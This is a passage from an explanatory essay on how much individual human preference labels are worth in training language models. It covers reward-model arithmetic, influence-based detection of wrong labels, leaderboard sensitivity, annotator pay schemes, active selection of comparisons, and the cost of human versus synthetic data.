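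Averaging an example's value over contexts doesn't make it intrinsic, because someone has to choose the contexts and how much weight each one gets. The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values differ in these choices, and Covert and colleagues' curves show that the choice of size alone can change which of two examples is better. An example does seem to have fixed properties, such as a correct label or a rare fact, that explain its effect in each context. But these properties give it a table of values, like the one for the students' notes, and the table still depends on the training procedure and the score.

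Diehl and Wilson's statement that "Valuations are subjective" is true of the choice of score, but it doesn't make the results a matter of opinion. Removing Chen's notes from the full set lowers accuracy by 4 points under the company's procedure, and anyone who repeats the experiment should find the same. A statement about a range of contexts can be just as objective if it specifies how the contexts were drawn, and it is more useful if it includes the spread as well as the average. The threshold example 0.6 is worth 0, 50 or 5 points depending on the context, and the average alone doesn't show the possible 50-point gain that is the reason to buy it.

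If one contribution adds at least as much as another to every dataset, its value is at least as high under any semivalue, so the two can be compared without knowing the rest of the data. Correct labels usually have this advantage over wrong ones, but neither Ana's notes nor Chen's are better in every dataset.

A single number can also be a fair approximation when there is little redundancy. Suppose that more data never hurts and that returns always diminish, and let q be the share of its stand-alone value that a contribution keeps when it is added to all the others. Patel and colleagues' argument implies that the contribution's leave-one-out value is then between q and 1 times its marginal contribution to any dataset. If q is 0.9, one number is accurate enough for almost every purpose. Chen's notes are worth 8 points alone and 4 when added to all the others, so q is 0.5 and the leave-one-out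 value could be too low by half. Ana's notes are worth 10 points alone and nothing when added to all the others, so no single number can describe their value.

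## The value of a human label or preference

Ana wrote her notes herself. Suppose the company now shows her a user's question and two answers from its model, and asks which answer is better. The question and both answers exist whether or not she takes the job, so she contributes only her judgement.

Valuation methods usually treat the question, the answers and the judgement as one training example and remove all three together. This can credit a labeller for the quality of answers they didn't write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which studies a common way of training on preferences, found that the quality of the preferred responses affects the trained model most, and that the quality of the rejected ones matters less. A person who compares excellent answers may therefore look more valuable than an equally careful person who compares poor ones. To measure the value of the judgement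 alone, a company has to keep the answers the same and change only the judgement.

In RLHF, a human judgement affects the language model only through the reward model. Its effect on the reward model is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The pull of one judgement

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into scores. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

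p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Only the gap between the scores matters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that comparisons therefore can't determine the scores themselves, since adding 100 to all of them would fit the data equally well. A judge who finds both answers terrible can't show this by choosing between them.

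If Ana prefers A, the loss on her comparison is −log p. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − p), so training widens the gap with strength 1 − p. If she prefers B, the loss is −log(1 − p), and training narrows the gap with strength p.

Suppose the model already gives A a 90% chance and Ana chooses A. Her judgement pulls the model towards A with a strength of only 0.1, which is lost if the judgement is deleted. Reversing the judgement replaces that pull with one of 0.9 towards B, a total change of 1. If p is the chance the model gave her choice, the two pulls are 1 − p and p, so the total is 1 whatever the model predicted. The same arithmetic applies when someone labels a photograph "cat" or "dog".

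Deleting and reversing a judgement are therefore different experiments, and their results can differ greatly. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, nine choose A, and the reward model fits their verdicts exactly by predicting 90%. At that prediction, the one vote for B influences the fit as much as the nine votes for A combined. Deleting one of the votes for A would change the prediction to eight out of nine, or 88.9%. Reversing that vote would change it to 80%, which is nine times as large a change.

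Deletion better measures what a particular judge added. If Ana turns the job down, the company will probably ask someone else. If the model's 90% matches the true share of people who prefer A, her replacement has a 90% chance of pulling towards A with a strength of 0.1 and a 10% chance of pulling towards B with a strength of 0.9. The expected pull is therefore zero, the same as if Ana's verdict were deleted. Reversal measures the harm done by a mistake, or the benefit of correcting one. If the reward model already predicts a wrong verdict with 90% confidence, deleting the verdict removes a pull of 0.1, while correcting it changes the pull by 1.

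A human judgement changes the model most in training when the model gave it a low probability. The change is equally large whether the annotator noticed that the more fluent answer gets a date wrong or clicked the wrong button. Influence functions also estimate whether the change lowers the loss on a validation set of trusted comparisons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the comparisons with the highest influence may not be the best to train on. They scored 5,000 comparisons by influence, divided them into thirds, and continued training two small language models on each third. The lowest third made the models worse on held-out comparisons, and the middle third steadily improved them. With the highest third, the held-out loss fell at first and then rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the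 validation set used to compute influence is an imperfect record of what people want, so the comparisons that match it best partly match its quirks. Redundancy may also contribute, since the examples with the highest influence are often very similar. Zhang and colleagues also found that a comparison that helps one model can harm another.

### Two votes on a leaderboard

The Bradley–Terry model also ranks chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, that removing two votes from a historical set of 57,477 (0.003%) was enough to change which model ranked first.

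They found the two votes by estimating each vote's influence on the gap between the top two models. They then removed the votes and recalculated all the scores exactly, so the change in the ranking is certain. Both votes were defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview, one by the 43rd-ranked model and one by the 45th. The formula gives such upsets a pull close to 1. Without them, GPT-4-1106-preview rose from second place to first.

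Removing two votes could change the top model because the top two were nearly level, and because Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, with about 1.65 billion possible pairs to choose from. The result therefore doesn't show that single votes carry much information, or that these two were wrong. Rankings that don't depend on opinions can be just as sensitive. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of the NBA. The ranking from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much steadier, and 92 of its 3,355 votes had to be removed to change the top model.

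A vote's influence on a ranking also differs from its influence on a trained model. A ranking has only a few dozen scores, and when two of them are close, a small change can reverse their order. A reward model has billions of parameters shared by all the comparisons, and developers normally judge it by its average performance. Removing two comparisons from its training data would probably change that average much less than using a new random seed would. If a company valued votes by their effect on who comes first, it would assign very high values to a few upsets, and those values would be almost no help in identifying which votes are useful for training.

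### Finding wrong judgements

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence estimates can help find bad judgements in a reward model's training data. They took 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another 4.17% to favour flattering ones. They trained reward models on the altered data, starting from Llama-3-8B, and estimated each comparison's influence with DataInf and compressed gradients.

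One purpose-built validation set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was also short, and the other contained 171 in which it was helpful without flattery. Min and colleagues measured success by the chance that a flipped label looked more suspect than an unflipped one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, while methods based on the reward model's uncertainty, or on a comparison's distance from the validation examples, scored about 0.6. Influence also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

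A validation set of 50 comparisons was enough, but it had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used comparisons from a different dataset, the score fell to 0.620.

People also reread some of the original labels, which nobody had flipped on purpose. They looked at the 100 that the length test rated most harmful and at 100 chosen at random:

| Labels | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
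| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Errors were more than three times as common among the suspect labels, so influence is a good way to decide which labels to check again. But 38 of the 100 suspect labels were correct, which makes it a poor basis for deleting labels or cutting anyone's pay. The validation set contained only cases where the short response was better, so a judge who correctly preferred a longer one could easily look biased.

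Finding wrong labels doesn't guarantee a better model either. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% that influence functions rated most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, and no other amount did better, but the gain was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons. To save computation, they had also left out the texts being summarised, so the reward model could not check whether a summary was accurate. Min and colleagues flipped the most harmful labels instead of deleting them, and accuracy rose significantly. But they tested on the same kind of specially chosen comparisons they had used to find the labels, so some improvement was to be expected.

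#### Teaching a novice

Influence can also show an annotator which of their judgements differ from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated this with responses that people had already rated for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated judge preferred the response with the higher weighted sum of these ratings. The expert gave correctness the most weight and verbosity a negative weight, while the novice used different weights.

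The novice judged 8,218 comparisons and the expert only 432. Min and colleagues trained a reward model on the novice's judgements, used the expert's as the validation set, and identified which of the novice's judgements helped and which hurt. They then adjusted the novice's weights to separate the two groups. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%. Two distance-based methods made the novice's judgements worse.

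The simulation leaves out much of what makes this hard for people. The expert and novice saw identical ratings and differed only in how they weighed them, but a real novice may not notice that an answer is incorrect. A person also can't adopt new weights as exactly as a program can. The experiment does show that a few hundred expert judgements contain enough information to diagnose a consistent difference in priorities.

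### From the reward model to the language model

Min and colleagues measured how a judgement affects the reward model, but users never see that model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to better language models.

One reason is that accuracy counts only which answer has the higher score. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the odds of writing answer A instead of B are multiplied by

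e^((r_A − r_B) / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.1, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.1, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. Both reward models rank A first and are equally accurate, but only the second would noticeably change the language model. A judgement that widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.5 would look worthless by accuracy.

Validation loss reflects the size of the gap, but only for answers in the validation set. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers and drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. A comparison that stops the reward model from overrating confident nonsense could be very valuable even if the validation set doesn't contain any. To measure that value, a company would have to trace the comparison's effect through both reward model training and reinforcement learning, which generates its own data as it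 goes.

#### Shapley values from one model per source

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids this problem by training the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's score to be

β log(probability of the answer under the model / probability under a reference model)

where β is a constant and the reference is normally a copy of the model from before this stage of training. It then uses the Bradley–Terry loss as before.

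*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to value whole sources of comparisons. With nine sources, an ordinary Shapley calculation would train a model on each of the 511 possible combinations, but this method needs only nine models.

They consider a model trained on one source after another, with the latest model serving as the reference for the next source. The loss depends only on how far the model moves from its reference. If training fits each source perfectly, a source therefore shifts the log-odds between any two answers by a fixed amount, whatever came before it. The company can measure this shift by training on that source alone. For any combination of sources S,

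log-odds after S = original log-odds + the sum of the shifts from the sources in S

Suppose the original model slightly prefers answer B, with log-odds of −1 for A. Three sources shift the log-odds by +2, +1.5 and −1.2, and the utility is 1 if the model ends up preferring A and 0 otherwise. Either of the first two sources alone makes the model prefer A, but adding the third to either one lowers the log-odds to −0.2 or −0.7, so the model prefers B. All three together give +1.3, so the model prefers A. The Shapley values are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The calculation requires scoring all eight combinations but training only three models.

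Real training never fits perfectly, so Tamine and colleagues compared the sums with models they had actually trained on three, six or nine sources. They tested four small language models, mostly using IPO, a close relative of DPO. The errors were at most twice the ordinary difference between two training runs with different seeds. They then used each combination to select answers from a fixed list and scored the selections with three different reward models. The sources' values were broadly similar under all three.

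The method saves a lot of computation, but training on sources in turn differs from the usual practice of mixing them. Suppose Ana and Ben each supply the same set of comparisons, in which people prefer A 73% of the time. With DPO and β set to 1, training on either set alone shifts the log-odds by 1. Training on both sets mixed together also shifts the log-odds by 1, because the share is still 73%. Training on one set and then the other shifts the log-odds by 2, as if 88% of people preferred A. Adding the shifts therefore counts a duplicate as further evidence, which is a serious flaw for pricing data that a company will mix. The method also values each source as a whole, so it can't distinguish careful judges from careless ones within a source.

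### Valuing annotators without a correct answer

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can't tell how good each of its annotators is from the finished model's performance, because it pools all their judgements, often with AI-generated data as well. Checking the judgements directly is also hard, since two careful people can prefer different answers.

Liu and colleagues imagine an annotator who judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. η can be estimated by having an expert redo some of the comparisons and counting how often the two agree, but this works badly when the answers are close. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert 52% of the time and an annotator who always answers at random agrees 50% of the time, so telling them apart takes about 4,900 checks. If 90% of people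 prefer one answer, careful judges agree 82% of the time and about 20 checks are enough.

For three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checks per annotator. If an annotator makes 1,000 judgements a week, the company might as well pay the expert to make the judgements instead.

Their alternative is to show the annotator some comparisons twice and count how often the two verdicts match. Someone flipping a coin would match 50% of the time, while a careful person might reach 95%, even when other people would disagree with them. The test needs no expert and works just as well on close comparisons. But it relies on careless people answering at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would match perfectly, and a preference for longer answers is one of the biases Min and colleagues were trying to find.

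The company then has to turn the results into pay. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the number of matches. They measure how much the company loses compared with the ideal case, where it observes η directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with rising pay.

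#### Paying people for predicting each other

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays for agreement, and Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, explain why it fails. An annotator who prefers the less popular answer, but expects 60% of the others to choose the popular one, can expect to earn more by falsely reporting the popular one.

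A better rule takes the rate at which two people's answers match on the same question and subtracts the rate at which they match on different questions. Someone who always gives the popular answer then scores zero on average, because their answers match other people's just as often on different questions. But these rules encourage honesty only if people want to maximise their average score. If the company pays a bonus only for very high scores, an annotator may do better by gambling on a rare answer that scores highly if someone else gives it too.

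*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a scoring rule designed specifically for comparisons. Suppose Ana says that answer A is better than answer B. The company finds one person who has compared a third answer, C, with B, and another who has compared C with A. Ana gains a point if the first person preferred C to B and loses one otherwise. She also gains a point if the second person preferred A to C and loses one otherwise. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so Ana scores higher on average by telling the truth. If the three answers are drawn at random and nobody makes mistakes, C beats B two thirds of the time and beats A one third of the time. Ana then averages 2/3 of a point for telling the truth, -2/3 for lying, and zero for flipping a coin.

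The rule needs no correct answer or expert, but it assumes that people broadly share a ranking and start with the same beliefs about how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction, and proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs. Chen and colleagues tested their rule on people's rankings of sushi and on music-listening data. Honest reports earned higher rewards than misreports, although neither dataset fully met the assumptions.

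A harder problem is that the annotators may agree on the wrong thing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that every such scheme also has an equilibrium in which the answers carry no information. Worse, if all the annotators picked the longer answer, which is a quick and perfectly consistent method, they would each earn the full 2/3 of a point under Chen and colleagues' rule, more than careful judges whose opinions vary.

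Even when peer prediction works, it rewards honesty and effort but doesn't measure how much a label contributes to the model. The fiftieth person to compare the same two answers can earn as much as the first. This may well be fair pay for the work, but the fiftieth judgement adds almost nothing to the model.

#### People who contradict themselves

All these schemes assume that annotators have preferences to report, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. One annotator in a widely used dataset rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, an annotator rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, and the harm of a reworded version of the request at 0.

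Such contradictions were common. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. About 20% of pairs in the first dataset and 36% in the second met that threshold. Annotators' demographics and political views explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid it by hiring people with different backgrounds or politics.

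Averaging over many annotators would not cancel out these contradictions in the second dataset, which concerns harmful requests, because they were not random. The more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

This shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 is unlikely to contradict themselves by 15 points, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

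### Whose judgement the validation set encodes

Influence scores, Shapley values and expert checks all compare annotators with a standard that the company has chosen. One objection is that this treats honest disagreement as error. If the company's experts like brief answers, everyone who prefers detailed ones will appear to harm the model, and a company that pays by measured value will pay them less for disagreeing.

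The Bradley–Terry loss shows when this happens. Suppose the model gives the brief answer a probability p, and a share q of the verdicts in the validation set favour it. To a first approximation, the value of one more judgement on the same pair of answers is proportional to

(1 − p)(q − p) for a vote for the brief answer

p(p − q) for a vote for the detailed one

Suppose 70% of people prefer the brief answer, the validation set records all their verdicts, and the model predicts 80%. A vote for the brief answer is worth −0.02, and a vote for the detailed one is worth +0.08, because the model underestimates how many people prefer the detailed answer. If the company instead replaces the verdicts in the validation set with the majority's choice, q becomes 1, and the same two votes are worth +0.04 and −0.16 respectively.

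The method penalises dissent when the validation set records one verdict where people gave several. A company can avoid this by keeping all the verdicts and scoring the model by its loss. Scoring by accuracy would remove the benefit of keeping them all, because a model that always ranks the brief answer first gets 70% of the verdicts right, and no vote for the detailed answer can improve on that.

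A one-sided validation set is sometimes the right choice. If one answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the company shouldn't want its model to reflect how many people missed the error. Min and colleagues excluded flattery for a similar reason. But a one-sided set can also mislead, since more than a third of the judgements that looked most harmful in their survey were correct.

The objection is strongest for questions of taste and values, where the company can't appeal to a fact. It can at least calculate the value of each person's judgements against several validation sets, each judged by a different group. If Chen's judgements improve the course model by the students' standards but harm it by the teachers', the company has to decide whom the model is for before it can say what his judgements are worth.

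## What the next human label adds

Suppose the company can afford one more comparison from Ana. It has to decide which two answers to show her, or whether to ask her at all, before it knows which she will prefer. The value of her judgement at that point is an average over the two possible outcomes:

expected value = p × U(D with "A is better") + (1 − p) × U(D with "B is better") − U(D)

Here D is the data the company already has, and p is its estimate of the chance that Ana prefers A. The company has to estimate the utilities too, because it can't train two new models for every question it might ask.

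### The information in an unknown answer

Researchers often calculate the expected information gain instead, which is easier. It measures how much an answer would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the right model. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) interprets maximizing this gain as looking for the question on which plausible models' predictions differ most.

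Suppose the data so far fits two versions of the reward model equally well. Version 1 favours worked examples and version 2 favours short answers. The company could show Ana one of two pairs:

- Two similar worked examples. Both versions give each answer a 50% chance.
- A worked example and a short answer. Version 1 gives the worked example a 90% chance, and version 2 gives it 10%.

On average, the two versions predict 50% for either pair, so Ana's choice is equally hard to predict. But her choice between the similar examples would leave the two versions equally plausible. Her choice between the different styles would make one version 90% likely. Let H be uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a 50:50 chance and 0.47 for a 90:10 chance. Then

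expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average H of the versions' predictions

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the similar examples and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the different styles. Paying for another label on a question that splits people evenly can therefore be a waste of money, even though the answer is uncertain.

The information a label provides usually differs from the amount expected beforehand. Suppose earlier labels have already made version 1 90% likely. Ana then has an 82% chance of picking the worked example, which would raise version 1 to 98.8% and reduce uncertainty by 0.37 bits. If she picks the short answer, the versions become equally likely and uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits. The expected gain is 0.21 bits, which neither outcome produces. The short answer would look harmful by this measure, even though it might be the first sign of a mistake. The expected gain also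 depends on the 82% being right. As *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) explains, the calculation weights each possible label by the probability the model currently assigns to it.

A label can also be informative without improving a decision. Suppose the company wants to choose one style for all its answers. It would now choose worked examples, with a 90% chance of being right. One more comparison would provide 0.21 bits of information but have an expected value of zero, because even a vote for the short answer would only make the two styles equally likely to be right. Two more comparisons from different students would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 97.2%, because the company would switch if both students preferred the short answer. The two labels are complements, since neither would produce any of this 7.2-percentage-point gain alone.

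A real reward model changes a little with every label, so its cut-offs are less sharp. But *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that a label can be informative about a model's parameters without improving the predictions that matter. For example, a comparison of two answers about medieval law might reveal a lot about the reward model but not improve its predictions for a chemistry course.

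### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Google DeepMind's system looks for this kind of disagreement. Asghari and colleagues used it to match the results of 200,000 conventional labels with fewer than 20,000. They attached 100 small networks to one large reward model, and each network separately estimates which answer people would prefer. For every request, a language model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The system gets a human label for the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most. When the request was to classify the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

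The system also updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. The conventional method collects all its comparisons on the original language model's answers before it starts training, so many of them concern answers that the improved model would no longer write. Updating as the labels arrived beat the conventional method even with randomly chosen pairs, and choosing informative pairs improved the results further. With continuous updating, performance collapsed after a while, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal.

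The same judge contributed more than ten times as much per label to one system as to the other, so a label's value depends on the algorithm it is collected for.

That judge was a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the system's own reward model assumes, without the errors people make when they are tired or misread a question. The simulator also scored the finished models. The gain might be smaller with real people.

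Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion conventional ones. They extrapolated from fitted curves to 5,000 times the number of conventional labels they tested.

#### When choosing doesn't help

Uncertainty is a useful guide only if the chosen comparison can reduce it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies a method that steers the language model towards answers of uncertain quality and then compares two of them. In one example, one answer is good and two are equally bad. If the system hasn't tried the good answer, it keeps producing the bad ones because their quality relative to the good one is uncertain. People are then asked to compare the bad answers with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that when the penalty for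 moving away from the original model is weak, this has at least about a one in six chance of continuing for an extremely long time.

Comparing every new answer with one from a fixed, poor model can also fail, because the new answer nearly always wins and people's choices provide little information. Li and Yan instead propose comparing answers from the two latest versions of the model. The method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks which kinds of comparison the data already covers and encourages the model to explore the rest. It beat several other methods in tests.

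Choosing comparisons at random sometimes works as well as using a selection method. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges in place of people to label the comparisons. Selection did not reliably increase how often the AI judge preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random choice. Selection did make training more stable for one weak model. With one of the judges, random pairs lowered that model's accuracy on standard tests by 12 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while selected pairs lowered it by 0.4 points.

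This result is compatible with Asghari and colleagues'. Oh and colleagues tested a method that picks requests to which the language model gives varied answers, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. It doesn't select pairs on which plausible reward models disagree, and when the predicted difference is large, it is often already clear which answer is better.

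Such pairs can still be useful for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favoured pairs with large predicted differences, and matched or beat the results from ordinary datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. These pairs may help because they give the language model a clearly good answer to learn from, even if the judgement itself adds little information.

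Whether selection is worth the extra computing also depends on the price of a label. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements of legal work, and their time was worth an estimated $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. At that price, a company can afford a lot of computing to avoid collecting an uninformative label.

### What a fixed budget buys

For the price of one well-chosen human label, a company may be able to buy about a hundred synthetic ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two at equal cost. They put the price of a human comparison at $1.30, and the price of a synthetic one at 1.02 cents for helpful answers and 1.94 cents for summaries. One human comparison therefore costs as much as 127 synthetic comparisons of helpful answers or 67 of summaries.

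For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations or posts in the voices of varied characters, along with two responses to each. A larger model then judged each pair 32 times, and the majority judgment became the label. Judging accounted for nearly all the cost. The human data came from existing datasets.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred responses, then used DPO to train them on the comparisons. They spent $100 to $1,000 on each kind of data, and also tried $13,000 of human data. They measured quality by the win rate, or how often an AI judge preferred the model's response to a reference response.

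Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. Spending more sometimes hurt performance. When the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, the helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence.

With up to $1,000 of the best human data for helpfulness, the models stayed close to their starting performance. With $13,000, two of the three beat the best result from synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues tested no budget in between on this task, so human data could have overtaken synthetic data anywhere from just above $1,000 to $13,000. For summaries, human data also helped at $13,000 but never matched synthetic data on any of the models.

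Small amounts of human data made one model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B could already summarise fairly well, and its win rate changed as follows:

| Human comparisons | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The first 230 comparisons lowered the win rate by 21 points, and the model needed about 6,000 to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning damaged an existing skill before there was enough data to improve it. The other two models had little skill to damage because they could barely summarise at the start.

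Combining the two kinds of data didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

#### How far to trust the comparison

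The experiment compares whole datasets, so it can't isolate the value of a human judgement. The human and synthetic datasets differed in their requests and responses as well as their labels, and the models learned from all of these. One human dataset took its labels from scores on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. The decline may have come from those scores or from training the models to write like forum commenters.

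The $1.30 is an estimate based on what another project paid crowdworkers, and it covers only their pay. An expert would cost far more. The main pattern held for every price from $1.00 to $1.60. The use of a small model to write the synthetic data adds more uncertainty than the price does, because a stronger model might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

The AI judge is another weakness. On helpfulness, it agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. But both annotators had helped write the paper, and they checked only 50 comparisons per task. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) shows how much agreement can depend on who gives the human ratings. One AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers.

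A model can also have a high win rate even though training has made it less accurate. In some of Oh and colleagues' experiments with a weak judge, models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. An AI judge may also favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the synthetic data, which would give models trained on that data an advantage.

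### A few human examples in a synthetic dataset

In an earlier experiment, small amounts of human data were much more useful. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, trained models to check claims against a source text or answer questions about it. They kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced human examples with synthetic ones from GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% lowered performance considerably. Including just 125 human examples in a training set of 5,000 reliably improved the results.

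The paper also estimates how many more synthetic examples would have brought the same improvement as adding 200 human examples to synthetic datasets. For WANLI, a dataset of claims and evidence, the average was 17,671, or about 88 for each human example. Human examples are therefore the cheaper way to get that improvement if one costs less than about 88 synthetic ones. The paper instead puts the threshold at 73 and says that human annotation is cheaper when a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one, which appears to reverse the two.

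The same division gives very different break-even prices for other datasets:

| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones (mean) | Median | Break-even price ratio (mean) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 1,410 | 185 |
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 88 | 85 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 87 | 30 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

These figures are rough because Ashok and May assumed that performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic data. If each doubling of that data adds half a point, human examples that add 2 points are worth four doublings, or 16 times the data. If the gain is mismeasured as 2.5 points, the estimate rises to 32 times. Ashok and May advise against taking the largest numbers literally, and see them as a sign that human data may offer something that synthetic data can't.

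#### Why the two experiments differ

The results probably differ partly because of the starting point. Banerjee and colleagues' small human datasets had to teach the model the whole task, including what an answer should look like. In Ashok and May's experiment, thousands of synthetic examples had already taught the model most of the task, and 200 human examples could supply what was missing. The same human examples may add little when used alone but a lot when added to a large synthetic dataset.

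The tasks also differed. Ashok and May's models had to decide whether a claim follows from the evidence, which has a right answer. Ashok and May normally tested them on human-written examples from the same dataset as the human training data. That data could therefore teach the conventions of the test, although it still helped when the test came from another dataset. Banerjee and colleagues had an AI judge rate general quality.

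Their failed mixtures also don't rule out the kind that worked for Ashok and May, because every one contained at least 9,500 human comparisons. None added just 200 human comparisons, which would have cost $260, to the best synthetic dataset. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this sort of test for future work, and until someone runs it, this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Other evidence also suggests that synthetic data stops helping sooner than human data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) trained text classifiers in many languages and found that human and synthetic examples were about equally useful up to 100 examples. After that, human data kept improving the models while the gains from synthetic data levelled off. With 400 examples, the gap reached 10% for languages with little available text and 5% for the others.

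### Dividing the work between people and models

If a model's labelling errors were random, people would rarely be worth their price. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, prove a bound in which a label with an error rate of ε counts as

(1 − 2ε)²

of a correct one. With 10% errors, a label is worth 0.64 of a correct one, and with 40% errors it is worth 0.04. At Banerjee and colleagues' price ratio of 127, even a model that was wrong 45% of the time would be a better buy than a perfect human.

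But a model's errors are often systematic, and collecting more labels doesn't average them out. Suppose the company wants to know what share of students prefer worked examples, and the true figure is about half. A human verdict costs $1.30. A model's verdict costs one cent, but the model's average is always one percentage point too high. The typical error of the estimate, in percentage points, is then:

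| Budget | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| $1,000 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| $13,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

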